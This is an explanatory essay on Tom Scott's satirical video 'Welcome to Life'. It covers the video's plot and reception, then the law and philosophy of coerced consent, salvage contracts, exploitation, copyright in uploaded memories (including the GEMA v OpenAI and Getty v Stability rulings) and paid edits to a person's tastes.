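# Tom Scott's "Welcome to Life": a digital afterlife run on terms of service

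## What happens in the video, and how it was received

"Welcome to Life" is a short science fiction video that Tom Scott released in May 2012, subtitled "the singularity, ruined by lawyers". A person who has died wakes as software on a company's computers. They must accept the company's contract, its prices and its right to alter their mind before their new life can begin, and the company will delete anyone who refuses. The video is a comedy that draws most of its jokes from the small print of websites and phone contracts. Lawyers and philosophers also take its premise seriously. The person exists only on somebody else's machines, agreed to this because the alternative was death, and can be edited like any other file.

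Scott is an English presenter and former web developer. In 2012 people knew him mostly for web satire, such as a 2004 parody of a British government website about emergencies that included advice on a zombie apocalypse, and Tweleted, a tool that showed posts people had deleted from Twitter.

### Uploading and the singularity

An upload is a person whose mind runs as software after a scan of the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how technology might gradually replace parts of the brain until nothing biological remains, or how a machine might scan the brain and load the result into a computer. Scott's customer was presumably scanned, since the video starts from a death. With either method, someone has to store the upload and keep it running, and the company that does so is the provider.

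The singularity is a supposed point at which technology advances so fast that it transforms human life. The usual argument for it is that if people build a machine more intelligent than they are, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. This argument doesn't require anybody to upload their mind, although popular accounts tend to treat the two ideas as one. The technology blog Techdirt covered Scott's video in a post called *How Copyright Would Make The 'Singularity' Infringement If It Ever Arrived*, which explained the singularity as the moment when computers become powerful enough for us to upload our minds. A reader objected that this was like saying space exploration is about mining asteroids. Scott uses the word in the loose, popular sense in his subtitle.

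Nobody has yet uploaded a person or any other animal. Much of the most advanced work by late 2026 concerned the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* put it at over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion. Such maps show how a nervous system is organised but not how it works, as 许 (2026) points out in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report on that autumn's main neuroscience meeting. Researchers at the meeting had used machine learning to work out part of this. They connected the map to a digital body, joining each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons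 that contract it. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of its neurons produced activity like that of a living fly making similar movements.

Recording a live brain is a separate difficulty. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method could yet record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once. Hobbyists nevertheless posted clips in September 2026 that appeared to show the male fly's brain playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He found that most of the clips whose code he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

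### The story

Scott puts the viewer in the place of a customer who wakes up and learns that they died in 2052. The fullest written account of what follows is on TV Tropes' fan-written wiki page *YMMV / Tom Scott*, which lists the video under "Nightmare Fuel".

When the customer starts to panic, the system calms them by changing their mental state directly. The moment is brief, but it is the first edit the provider makes to the customer's mind, and it happens before the customer has agreed to anything. The customer then considers the contract in a mood the provider chose.

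Then come the terms of service, the standard contract a company sets for its users. They are long, and a customer who rejects them is deleted immediately, whereas someone who dislikes a website's terms can just close the page. Whether agreement under threat of deletion is binding is a real question in contract law, but the rest of the story only makes sense if the customer agrees.

For a moment the bargain looks good. Customers have plenty to do in their new life, and they can reshape their simulated bodies and talk to family members who are still alive. This afterlife compares well with most traditional ones, partly because living relatives can confirm that it exists.

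After promising these comforts, the provider reveals that it sells life in tiers, each with its own price and limits. Many of the comforts belong to tiers that only the rich can afford. This customer can afford tier three, so there is no real choice of tier, and the only other option ends in deletion.

Advertising pays for tier three. Some ads appear around the customer throughout the simulation, which is unpleasant but familiar from free music services, except that the customer cannot get away from them. The provider may also change the customer's mind so that it prefers the sponsors' products. This goes much further than ordinary advertising, which often fails to persuade, because the sponsors are buying the preference itself and the customer cannot resist it.

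Next comes throttling, which means slowing or switching off part of a service when capacity is short, as phone and internet companies do to heavy users at busy times. In the video, the provider can limit or disable complicated mental processes, including subconscious thought, creativity and self-awareness, when the load on its servers gets too high. Switching off self-awareness is the best joke in the video and possibly the nastiest. It would suit the company best, because a customer without self-awareness could not notice the outage or complain about it.

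Next, the provider says it will adjust any of the customer's patterns of thought that conflict with certain legal rulings. The company isn't trying to sell anything here. It is simply avoiding legal trouble, much as a website takes down a page after a lawyer's letter. A court that rules against a living person can affect what they do, say or own, but it has no way to alter what they think, as the provider in the video can.

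Finally, the customer must pay a licence fee to keep any memories of copyrighted works, or the provider will delete those memories. Scott assumes that remembering a song counts as copying it, which is a big assumption about copyright law, but a funny one. The customer, who could barely afford to exist, cannot pay this fee either.

The video ends with the question "Do you wish to continue?", which Scott leaves unanswered. The wording is familiar from software installation, but here the customer is also being asked whether they want to go on living. A viewer could hear the question as a last piece of corporate politeness or as the first honest offer in the transaction.

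Almost everything in this sequence was already familiar in 2012, when people clicked through contracts they had not read, put up with advertisements in return for free services, and lost access to music they thought they had bought. Scott's one real change is to apply these practices to the customer's own mind. The intrusions become steadily more personal, starting with advertisements in the customer's surroundings and moving on to their tastes, ability to think, and opinions, and finally to their past. No step is much bigger than the one before, which is probably why the video stays funny for as long as it does.

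### Earlier fiction

Companies sold the afterlife in fiction well before Scott's video. In Robert Sheckley's novel *Immortality, Inc.* (1959), survival after death is a scientific fact and a corporation supplies it to those who can pay.

Two later novels influenced Scott more directly. The earliest notice of the video, which Boing Boing (2012) published on 11 May, includes a first-person note that is almost certainly Scott's own. It credits Jim Munroe's *Everyone in Silico* (2002) with introducing him to the idea of a corporate-sponsored afterlife, and Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular* (2007) with introducing him to "the horrifying idea of consciousness slums". The phrase presumably refers to places where poor minds get by on whatever computing power they can afford, much like the video's tier three. The note credits neither novel with the licence fee for songs or the thoughts adjusted to suit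 a court, the parts that the subtitle advertises, so these may well be Scott's own ideas.

Techdirt readers named other precursors. One remembered similar stories in the magazine *Analog* in the 1970s. Another mentioned *Overdrawn at the Memory Bank*, a 1983 television film about a programmer at the company Novicorp, in a future that prohibits the arts. His employer catches him watching *Casablanca* at his workstation and transfers his mind into a baboon to reform him. Meanwhile, someone mislays his body, and the company has to keep his mind running in its central computer, where it can last only for a limited time. The film resembles Scott's video more closely than it first appears to, because the man's survival depends on a corporate machine with limited capacity and his troubles began with an old film he was not supposed to have in his head.

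### What the notices made of it

The first reviewers mostly wrote a paragraph or two about whichever joke was closest to their own concerns. Boing Boing focused on the contract, describing the video as being about the end-user licence agreement (EULA) that people will have to click through when they die. It compared the terms to the non-negotiable ones on social media sites at the time.

io9's *After the Singularity, heaven will be filled with pop-up ads* takes its headline from the advertising, but its writer's favourite part was the removal of copyrighted memories. The writer joked that having Chaka Khan's "Ain't Nobody" taken out of their head would be their very definition of Hell. The joke conveys something a plot summary misses: the deletion hurts because a song someone has loved for years can hardly be separated from the rest of their mind.

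Techdirt, which has long campaigned against what it sees as excessive copyright, came closest to making an argument. In a late May post, it called the scenario silly and the singularity "a bit nutty", but drew a practical lesson from them. It said copyright law is always badly prepared for large changes in technology, and that fixing one small problem, such as how to buy music online, does little for the bigger ones that appear as more of life moves onto networks. People were already using Google as a kind of "backup brain", it said, and if they one day back up their actual memories, copyright law may prohibit it. The claim about uploads is only a guess, but even without uploads, rules about copying affect people more when more of what they know is stored on machines.

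In the comments under that post, one reader jokingly told another that he owed $500,000 before he could become immortal, because his parents had given a public performance of *Toy Story 3* by showing it at his ninth birthday party. Someone else drafted a mock contract for the unborn, with a brain chip to block any sight or sound they had not paid for in advance and a "cancel" button for those who would rather not be born. Other readers were not amused. One complained about how far Techdirt would go to find something bad to say about copyright, and another hated to think that copyright holders would ever be "that stupidly insensitive".

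The last of these is a reasonable objection to the video as prediction, since a company that wiped its customers' childhoods would have a public relations problem. It is a weaker objection to the video as satire, because nobody in the story has to decide to be cruel. A system applies an existing rule about copies to a new kind of storage because no one has stopped it.

Steve Thorngate (2012), in *Welcome to life. Do you wish to continue?*, recommended the video to readers of *The Christian Century*, an American Protestant magazine, on 1 June. One might expect a religious magazine to have views on a manufactured heaven. Thorngate's two sentences are about money: somebody works out how to make consciousness functionally immortal and then sets about monetising it. He found this "fairly terrifying". (He also has the mind going into an artificial body, where TV Tropes describes a simulated one.)

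The video was still circulating in December 2014. Colm Gorey (2014), in *Gigglebit*, a light daily column on the technology news site Silicon Republic, compared it with that year's film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a murdered man whose colleagues upload him to a quantum computer. Depp's character gets onto the internet and tries to take over the world. Gorey thought the corporations and lawyers were the more realistic threat, and called Scott's version "frighteningly-real". The upload in *Transcendence* has power that everyone else has to fear, whereas Scott's has so little that it cannot afford to keep a song.

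Gorey, Thorngate and the writers at Boing Boing, io9 and Techdirt didn't mention the throttled thoughts, the adjustments for legal rulings or the calming at the start. These are arguably the most disturbing things in the video, but they have the least connection to anything that annoyed people about the internet in 2012, which may be why these writers left them out. The exception is TV Tropes, whose page lists all three alongside several of Scott's later pieces about unpleasant futures.

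The video clearly got some attention after its release. io9 found it through the community forum MetaFilter, and Techdirt through the radio programme *On the Media*. Live Forever Club's *Tom Scott*, a profile on a site for people interested in life extension, lists it as "thought-provoking but humorous" alongside Scott's visit to a company that freezes the dead. No scholarly work in law, ethics or philosophy that cites the video has come to light, nor has any forum discussion that uses it to argue about digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, whether or not they began as human beings. A book may well mention it in passing, but on present evidence it has had almost no influence on the serious literature. The legal scholars Marinotti and Lubin (2021) used a fictional provider from the television series *Upload* when they compared such a company's terms of service with real contract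 law.

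## Agreeing to terms when refusal means deletion

Suppose the customer in Scott's video accepts the terms and later takes the provider to court. Their lawyer might argue like this:

1. The only alternative to accepting was deletion.
2. The provider wrote every term and would not change any of them.
3. The provider calmed the customer's mind before asking for an answer.
4. Nobody who agrees under those conditions consents freely, and a contract needs free consent.
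5. So the contract does not bind the customer.

The main reason to doubt that the customer's agreement is binding is that refusing means deletion. Many binding contracts are written by one party, and people often sign things in odd moods. But the provider would deny that it threatened anyone, and would say that the customer was already dead and it offered them a life.

### Threat or offer

Most modern discussion of this problem goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds that one party coerces another when it sets out to stop them doing something, credibly tells them that it will make that choice worse for them, and they hold back partly for that reason. The video fits this account well enough if the thing to be stopped is refusing the contract. But "worse" is difficult to apply, because a company selling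 a life-saving drug can say "your money or your life" just as a robber can.

Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If the person refused, a threat would leave them worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does him some service. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. Nozick uses the baseline the victim prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

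The provider's terms are quite a generous offer compared with being dead, but they are a threat if the customer has a right to go on existing once running. The customer would certainly prefer to have that right, but that doesn't show that it exists. People would also prefer free electricity, and an electricity company doesn't coerce them by cutting off those who won't pay.

A better test is when the provider asks. If it asked before starting the software, a refusal would leave the person dead of whatever had killed them, and according to Kiener's *Coercion*, almost all theorists think that coercion has to come from people, not mere circumstances. Scott's provider asks afterwards. By then somebody exists who is frightened enough to need calming, and the provider has to act to delete them. It is as if a boat's crew pulled a swimmer out of the sea, gave them a blanket, and only then mentioned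 the fare and the option of going back in. The crew couldn't defend themselves by saying that the swimmer was drowning when they met.

Asking for consent before the upload would not solve everything. In the television series *Upload*, Nathan Brown is in hospital after a car crash and has to choose between an operation he may not survive and an upload to a commercial afterlife. His girlfriend, who is paying, urges him to "just sign the thing". Bhargava counts this as manipulation. Nathan's consent is certainly not careful, although he does at least choose before he is uploaded.

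Some philosophers think an offer can coerce as well. Joel Feinberg's example is a lecherous millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. He has no control over the illness, but he uses it to leave her with no acceptable way to refuse. The teaching notes *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) explain that Feinberg called this a coercive offer that also enhances her freedom, because it gives her a way to save her child that she didn't have before. The offer in the video seems to be both coercive and freedom-enhancing too. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion draws heavily on court cases, thought there was no single correct baseline for cases like the millionaire's, and that the choice depends on what the charge of coercion is supposed to achieve, which in the video's case is getting somebody out of a contract.

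### What courts do with rescuers

Judges have long dealt with a similar bargain at sea, where the first to reach a ship in trouble can name a price. The best-known demand came in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), where a tug offered a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope". Cooper's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1996) lists that case among examples of clearly extortionate demands.

Cooper, an Australian federal judge, recounts an earlier case. In 1875 the steamship *Medina* struck a rock in the Red Sea with 550 pilgrims on board. The rock stood six feet above the water and barely had room for them to stand. The captain of a passing ship, the *Timor*, turned down £1,500 and then £2,000, refused to let an arbitrator fix the sum, and held out for £4,000, as much as the passage money for the original voyage. The *Medina*'s captain agreed. The *Timor* carried everyone to Jeddah without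 much difficulty. The *Medina*'s owners then refused to pay, and the courts sided with them twice. One appeal judge called the price grossly exorbitant and said that the prospect of leaving 550 people to drown was "compulsion to the mind of any honest man".

A shipowner's desperation alone would not have invalidated a rescue agreement. The trial judge in the *Medina* case observed in another judgment that every shipowner who accepts rescue is in a sense compelled to, but that this is duress only if the rescuer goes beyond all reasonable limits, lies, or stirs up groundless fears. In 1898 the US Supreme Court upheld a $22,000 contract to free a stranded steamship, the *Elfrida*, and said it thought the parties had made the contract with unusual care. English judges settled on enforcing a rescue agreement unless it was "manifestly unfair and unjust", in which case they would set fair terms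 instead.

Under this rule, the customer in the video would still have to pay for their afterlife. A judge would set a reasonable charge for the computing and probably throw out the fee for remembering songs, much as the *Timor* was entitled to some payment for its trouble but not to £4,000.

Maritime judges, however, are unusually willing to rewrite a bargain. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that in ordinary contract law, judges in duress cases look at how one side obtained the other's consent, while in salvage cases they also look at whether the terms are fair. Duress requires illegitimate pressure, and hard bargaining doesn't count. Cooper describes a company that hired two ships and told the owners it would go bankrupt unless they cut the rate. The judge thought this was only commercial pressure. In another case, a shipbuilder threatened to cancel a tanker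 unless the buyers paid ten percent more on the remaining instalments, and the judge found duress because the builder had no legal excuse for the threat.

The tanker's buyers still lost, because they had said nothing for months after delivery and the judge held that their silence meant they had accepted the new price. An upload who lives quietly on tier three for a year could run into the same problem. The upload would have a good reply, which is that the buyers were out of the shipbuilder's power once they had their tanker, while an upload always remains in the provider's power.

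Judges can also strike out unfair terms without finding duress. In Britain, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the balance of rights and duties significantly against the consumer. Judges cannot use this test to decide whether a price is too high if the company stated it clearly and prominently. So a court might strike out the provider's right to switch off a customer's creativity but leave the price of tier three alone. American courts have a similar doctrine, unconscionability, which usually requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the stronger side. All of this assumes that an upload is a legal person, able to hold rights and sue, but no law yet gives uploads that status.

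### Terms that nobody reads

In a contract of adhesion, one side writes the terms and the other can only accept or refuse them as a whole. Train tickets and phone plans work this way. Courts enforce most such contracts, and it would be hard to run a railway without them. Critics usually object that customers agree to terms they don't know about, and there is good evidence that this happens.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, who study communication, invited students to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Their sample was 543 undergraduates, according to ThatsNonsense's *Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child*. They based the terms of service on LinkedIn's and added clauses that let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that took the user's first-born child as payment. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the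 terms, and 93 percent accepted them. Those who declined spent about a minute and a half longer. Ninety-eight percent missed the added clauses, so most of the 7 percent who declined must have had some other reason.

This is strong evidence that people click through contracts when little seems to be at stake. The students saw the terms as a nuisance to get past before using a website, and they were more or less right, since no court would have enforced a clause requiring them to give up a baby. It isn't evidence of how people would behave if their lives depended on whether they agreed. Scott's customer has every reason to read closely, and has time to do so if the provider is willing to wait.

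The students' problem was ignorance, which a few minutes of careful reading would have fixed. They could have spotted the clause about the child and closed the page. Scott's customer could know the contract by heart and would still have to accept it, because refusal means deletion. Shorter terms and plainer English, the usual remedies for websites, would be worth having, since the customer would understand what was happening to them, but they would still have no choice.

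### The calming

The provider has a decent excuse for calming the customer. Someone who has just learned that they are dead is in no state to read a contract, and panic impairs judgement at least as much as a sedative does. Calming the customer might have improved their consent if a neutral doctor had done it and the customer could have asked the doctor to stop.

But the provider wants a particular answer. Philosophers have worried about much gentler influences than the calming. Kiener mentions a scheme in El Paso in which researchers put mirrors in supermarket trolleys to make shoppers think about their weight while buying food. One philosopher argued that the shame this caused could amount to coercion. A shopper can look away from a mirror, but the calming acts on the customer's feelings without going through anything they see or decide. This makes it more like physical force than persuasion,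 even if it feels pleasant.

Removing the customer's fear also destroys evidence. The tanker's buyers lost because they had not protested, and fear normally makes people protest. A recording of Scott's customer accepting the terms would show a relaxed person saying yes. A court would need to know what the provider had changed, and whether the same person would have agreed without the change. The provider would probably hold the only records the court could use to determine either.

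The calming therefore strengthens the customer's case, but a terrified customer who accepted to avoid deletion would have much the same complaint.

### Good deals that exploit

Even if the contract is valid, it may still be unethical. Wertheimer pointed out that a deal can leave both sides better off and still exploit one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker who gets lost in a desert and meets a seller whose price for one bottle of water is $1,000. The hiker values her life at more than $1,000, so paying leaves her better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if the seller had treated her fairly. In the same way, the provider could show that every customer benefits from the contract and still be exploiting them.

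It is harder to say what a fair price would be. Splitting the gains from the deal equally would have the seller charge more, because the hiker already gains far more than he does: she gets her life and he gets $1,000. The same is true of an upload.

John Locke used the market price instead. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, but he saw nothing wrong with selling corn at a high price in a town close to famine, where everybody pays the same, so long as the buyers can afford it. Uploading is more like the famine. Every new customer is dead, so there is no price paid by less desperate customers to compare with, and a provider could charge the going rate and still profit from desperation. The main limit on the price is then Locke's condition that buyers can afford it, and Scott's customer can barely afford tier three.

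### Tiers and the cost of staying on

The provider's best reply is that running an upload means paying for electricity, repairs and replacement machines for as long as the customer lasts, whereas the *Timor* had to make only one trip. Selling tiers lets the rich pay more while the poor get something. In *Upload*, Nathan's customer service agent, Nora, defends her employer in much this way, telling him that the company could not keep improving its technology without premium subscriptions.

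She says this after Nathan discovers the residents known as 2Gigs, who live on two gigabytes of data a month. Thinking uses up the allowance, and when it runs out they freeze until somebody pays. A boy among them can read only the five free pages of his Harry Potter book. The arrangement is miserable but less harsh than Scott's, because a frozen resident can start again. It also shows a gap in the provider's reply. Running a mind presumably costs far more than storing a stopped one, so high running costs are a much weaker reason to delete a customer who can't pay than to pause them.

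Suppose a customer leaves an estate of $600,000 that earns 2 percent a year after inflation, and running their upload costs $30,000 a year, paid at the end of each year from 2053. The money lasts ln(C / (C − rE)) / ln(1 + r) years, where E is the estate, C the yearly bill and r the rate of return. Here that is just under 26 years. Suppose also that running the upload at half speed costs half as much.

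| Arrangement | Customer's yearly bill | Year the money ends |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | $30,000 | 2078 |
| Advertising pays $12,000 a year | $18,000 | 2108 |
| Advertising pays $18,000 a year | $12,000 | Never |
| No advertising, half speed | $15,000 | 2134 |

Advertising that covers 40 percent of the cost, or $12,000, more than doubles the customer's time, because the estate keeps earning interest while the sponsors pay. Refusing it would shorten this customer's life by about 30 years, so it would be strange to tell them they can always opt out. At 60 percent, or $18,000, the interest covers the rest of the bill and the money need never run out, but only as long as the sponsors stay interested.

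Running slowly also helps. The half-speed customer lasts 81 calendar years and experiences about 41 years, compared with 26 at full speed. A provider that wanted to help people who were short of money could offer this long before switching off anyone's self-awareness.

### Earning a living

An upload whose money is running out might look for work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects most uploads, which he calls "ems", to earn enough to stay alive and not much more. Software is cheap to copy, so if an upload earns well above their running costs, somebody can profit by making another copy who will do the job for slightly less. This repeats until the wage is close to what it costs to run a copy. It can't stay much lower, because copies who can't cover their costs stop running. Marx thought employers paid workers just enough to keep them alive and working, which for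 an upload would be the bill for running them.

Hanson's argument depends on unrestricted copying. If uploads could refuse to be copied, or a law limited the number of copies, wages could stay well above running costs. His forecast is therefore partly about rights, and Sarah O'Connor complained in the *Financial Times* that the book covers them too little.

If Hanson is right, Scott's customer would be worse off than the typical upload in Hanson's book. Employers would copy the best accountant they could find, so a dead person with ordinary skills would have to compete with thousands of copies of that accountant and might not earn enough to cover their own running costs.

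It isn't obvious that anybody exploits uploads who earn so little. On one account in economics, employers exploit workers by paying them less than they add to output, which cannot happen in a perfectly competitive market. The *Exploitation* entry sensibly replies that a definition shouldn't settle a moral question. David Zimmerman's test in *Coercive Wage Offers* is more useful. He thought a poor job offer was coercive if the person making it also kept the worker from finding something better. By that test, a provider would be coercing its customers if it hired them for only what it costs to run them and blocked them from working for anyone else.

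In *Upload*, the dead are not allowed to work and depend on living people to pay. Nathan's girlfriend threatens to delete his account when he displeases her.

The *Black Mirror* episode "Common People" (2025) is about a husband who pays a subscription to keep his wife conscious. Amanda, a teacher, falls into a coma with a brain tumour, and a company called Rivermind offers to copy the damaged part of her mind to its servers and stream it back into her head. The surgery is free, but the subscription costs $300 a month. Mike, a welder, signs. Amanda still has her body, so she is not an upload, but the company can switch her off just as easily. Rivermind then introduces a more expensive tier, and Amanda's service gets worse. She sleeps longer and longer and recites advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it. Mike works overtime, and later humiliates himself online for money.

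According to the teaching notes *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a merchant who raises prices is making his customers a poorer offer, not threatening them. Rivermind could defend its higher prices this way, but the argument works for a shop, where customers can leave with what they have already bought. When Mike first signed, refusing would have left Amanda to die of her tumour. By the time the price goes up, she is back at work in a classroom, and the company will turn her off if he refuses.

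## Changing a mind for rights holders, sponsors and the law

Rivermind charges for Amanda's consciousness and also puts advertisements into her speech. Scott's provider goes further and alters the customer's mind. It deletes memories of copyrighted works, shifts tastes towards sponsors' products, throttles mental processes and adjusts thoughts that conflict with legal rulings.

These changes would take more knowledge than uploading does. A company could in principle copy a brain neuron by neuron without knowing which neurons hold a particular song, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. To delete the song, the company would have to know which neurons hold it and what else they do. Scott's comedy reasonably skips this difficulty, but a real provider that edited minds with only a rough understanding of them would probably remove more than it meant to.

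### Copyright in a memory

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act, reprinted in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VI*, gives the owner of a work's copyright the exclusive right to reproduce it in copies. Section 101 defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it directly or with a machine. (Objects that hold sound recordings are "phonorecords", with a very similar definition.) The work must be "sufficiently permanent or stable" to last for more than a transitory period. In Britain, section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines copying a literary or musical work as "reproducing the work in any material form", including "storing the work in any medium by electronic means".

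Read literally, the American definition comes close to covering a brain. A brain is a material object that can hold a song for seventy years, and its owner can sing the song on request. But the law does not treat remembering as copying. Nobody else can get at the memory, so copyright controls what people do with it. In 1976 an American judge found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" by subconsciously reusing its tune in "My Sweet Lord", but Harrison owed nothing for remembering the older song.

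Copyright doesn't restrict the private enjoyment of a work. People can replay a film at home as often as they like, because the law restricts only public performance. One Techdirt reader proposed, in mock outrage, going further with a meter in the brain that would charge people each time they replayed a remembered film.

Uploading changes the legal position because it puts the song in a file on the provider's machine. The provider can copy the file and might be able to extract the song without asking the customer. The British wording about electronic storage fits this rather well. The scan is also a new act of reproduction, done by a company for money. Rights holders would therefore sue the provider rather than the customer, which gives the provider a good reason to delete the song before that happens.

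The provider's best defence would be that it isn't storing the song. A brain has no separate recording of "Ain't Nobody", just a large number of connections that let someone sing it. Two courts considered a similar defence in November 2025, when AI companies had to explain what their trained models contained.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the lyrics of nine songs. They included Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and a children's song about Christmas baking. GEMA's lawyers turned off the chatbot's web search and asked it simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and it produced the lyrics with some changes. OpenAI replied that no identifiable piece of data in its models contained the lyrics, and that training had only adjusted the models' parameters, the numbers that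 determine their output.

The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November. It held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that memorised lyrics are a reproduction even when they are split across the model's parameters, because people can extract them. According to the summary in PwC's *LG München*, the court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

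A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy, because making the model in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge accepted that an intangible thing can count as an "article" under the relevant law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, she also accepted that there was evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's pictures. But she rejected the claim, finding that the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with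 Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The model in the Munich case produced the lyrics when asked, whereas the judge in London found that the model there had never contained the pictures.

Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Its appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reported GEMA's second victory in the same court, against the music generator Suno. That ruling wasn't final either. Getty got permission in December 2025 to appeal on a point that the High Court thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for software generally (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

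Scott's customer would do badly under the Munich ruling. If they can sing most of a favourite song, the provider has a copy of it. Getting some of the words wrong might not help, because ChatGPT did too in the Munich case. The London ruling would help only if a court found that the upload doesn't store the songs, which would be hard to argue if the customer can sing them.

But a trained model differs from a person's memory in ways that ought to matter. OpenAI used the lyrics to build a product that answers millions of people, some of whom might otherwise have got the lyrics from a licensed source. The customer heard the songs on the radio, or paid for them, and remembers them for their own sake. OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that training a model resembles enjoying a work, which copyright does not restrict, but a person remembering a song is in fact enjoying it.

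Deletion also harms a person more. A chatbot that can no longer recite "Über den Wolken" is otherwise about as useful as before, but the customer would lose part of their own past. Copyright doesn't protect ideas or titles, so the provider would have to remove only the words and the tune. The io9 writer who dreaded losing "Ain't Nobody" might still know its name and remember loving it, but be unable to hum it.

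Rights holders would gain very little if the provider deleted a song from a customer's memory, unless the customer bought it again. They make money from the threat of deletion, when customers pay the licence fee. Deletion removes a legal risk for the provider. Rights holders would have a much stronger complaint if the provider sold access to the customer's memory as a jukebox, but a court could forbid that and leave the memory intact.

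### Fair use or a new exception

Another Techdirt reader wondered whether a remembered song would be fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the market. Songs are creative, people often remember them whole, and the provider has a commercial purpose, all of which count against the customer. But keeping a person's mind intact is a very good purpose, and a dead person's memories hardly compete with record sales. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record whole television programmes at home to watch later, and an upload's memories seem at least as innocent. The argument would weaken if the provider improved the customer's memory until it was as good as a recording.

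Britain has no general fair use rule, only a list of specific exceptions. In 2014 the government added one that let people make private copies of music they had bought. The High Court quashed it the next year because ministers hadn't justified giving the music industry no compensation. Relying on an exception written for something else would also be risky. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them by computer, but LG München I applied this only to assembling the training data, not to the copies that arise in training.

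Copyright law probably needn't produce Scott's result. Lawmakers could easily write an exception for uploads, and many voters would have dead relatives who needed it. But an exception would only remove the provider's legal reason for charging the fee. The provider could keep the fee in its contract and say its lawyers required it. Under British law, a contract already cannot override the copyright exceptions for quotation and parody, and an exception for uploads would need the same protection.

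### Tastes for sale

Brain treatment can already change someone's tastes by accident. In 2014 the Dutch researchers Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes that stimulated his brain. Some months later he fell in love with Johnny Cash's music, bought the CDs and DVDs, and listened to nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

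Nobody had paid for that effect. Suppose instead that a cola company pays the provider to make Scott's customer love its cola. The customer drinks it every day and reports being very satisfied in the provider's survey. The sponsor gains a buyer, the provider gains a fee, and the customer gets the cheaper tier. Whether the edit itself makes the customer better off depends on what welfare is.

Hedonism is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so a hedonist would say the customer is better off if the cola gives them more pleasure than whatever they drank before. But the sponsor is paying for sales, and people can want things without enjoying them. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that electrically stimulating part of the brain could make rats eat more without showing more signs of liking the food. A customer who craved the cola but barely enjoyed it would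 be just as profitable, and a hedonist would say the sponsor had harmed them.

Another view is that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that counts against this view. Someone offers you a free lifetime supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake up each morning with a strong desire for another dose. If welfare is the sum of your satisfied desires, you should accept, because you would have and satisfy a new strong desire every day, but almost nobody would think this made their life better.

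Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not live as an addict, however reliable the supply, and Scott's customer would presumably rather choose their own drinks. But the provider can edit that preference too. Counting only the preferences the customer had before the edit doesn't solve the problem, because tastes change all the time, and a man who loves olives isn't worse off because he hated them as a boy. The best answer is probably that he came to like olives by eating them, so how a preference was formed matters as well as whether it is satisfied.

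Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, friendship and control over one's own life. Editing a customer to like cola hardly affects the first two but clearly reduces the third. The case is harder if the sponsor runs a language school. A sudden passion for Portuguese could bring the customer knowledge and new friends, perhaps enough to outweigh the loss of control. Someone who still objects has to say that it can be wrong to change a person's mind for a fee even when the change is good for them. This seems right, since most people would be angry to find that their doctor had secretly made them enjoy exercise, even if they were now very fit.

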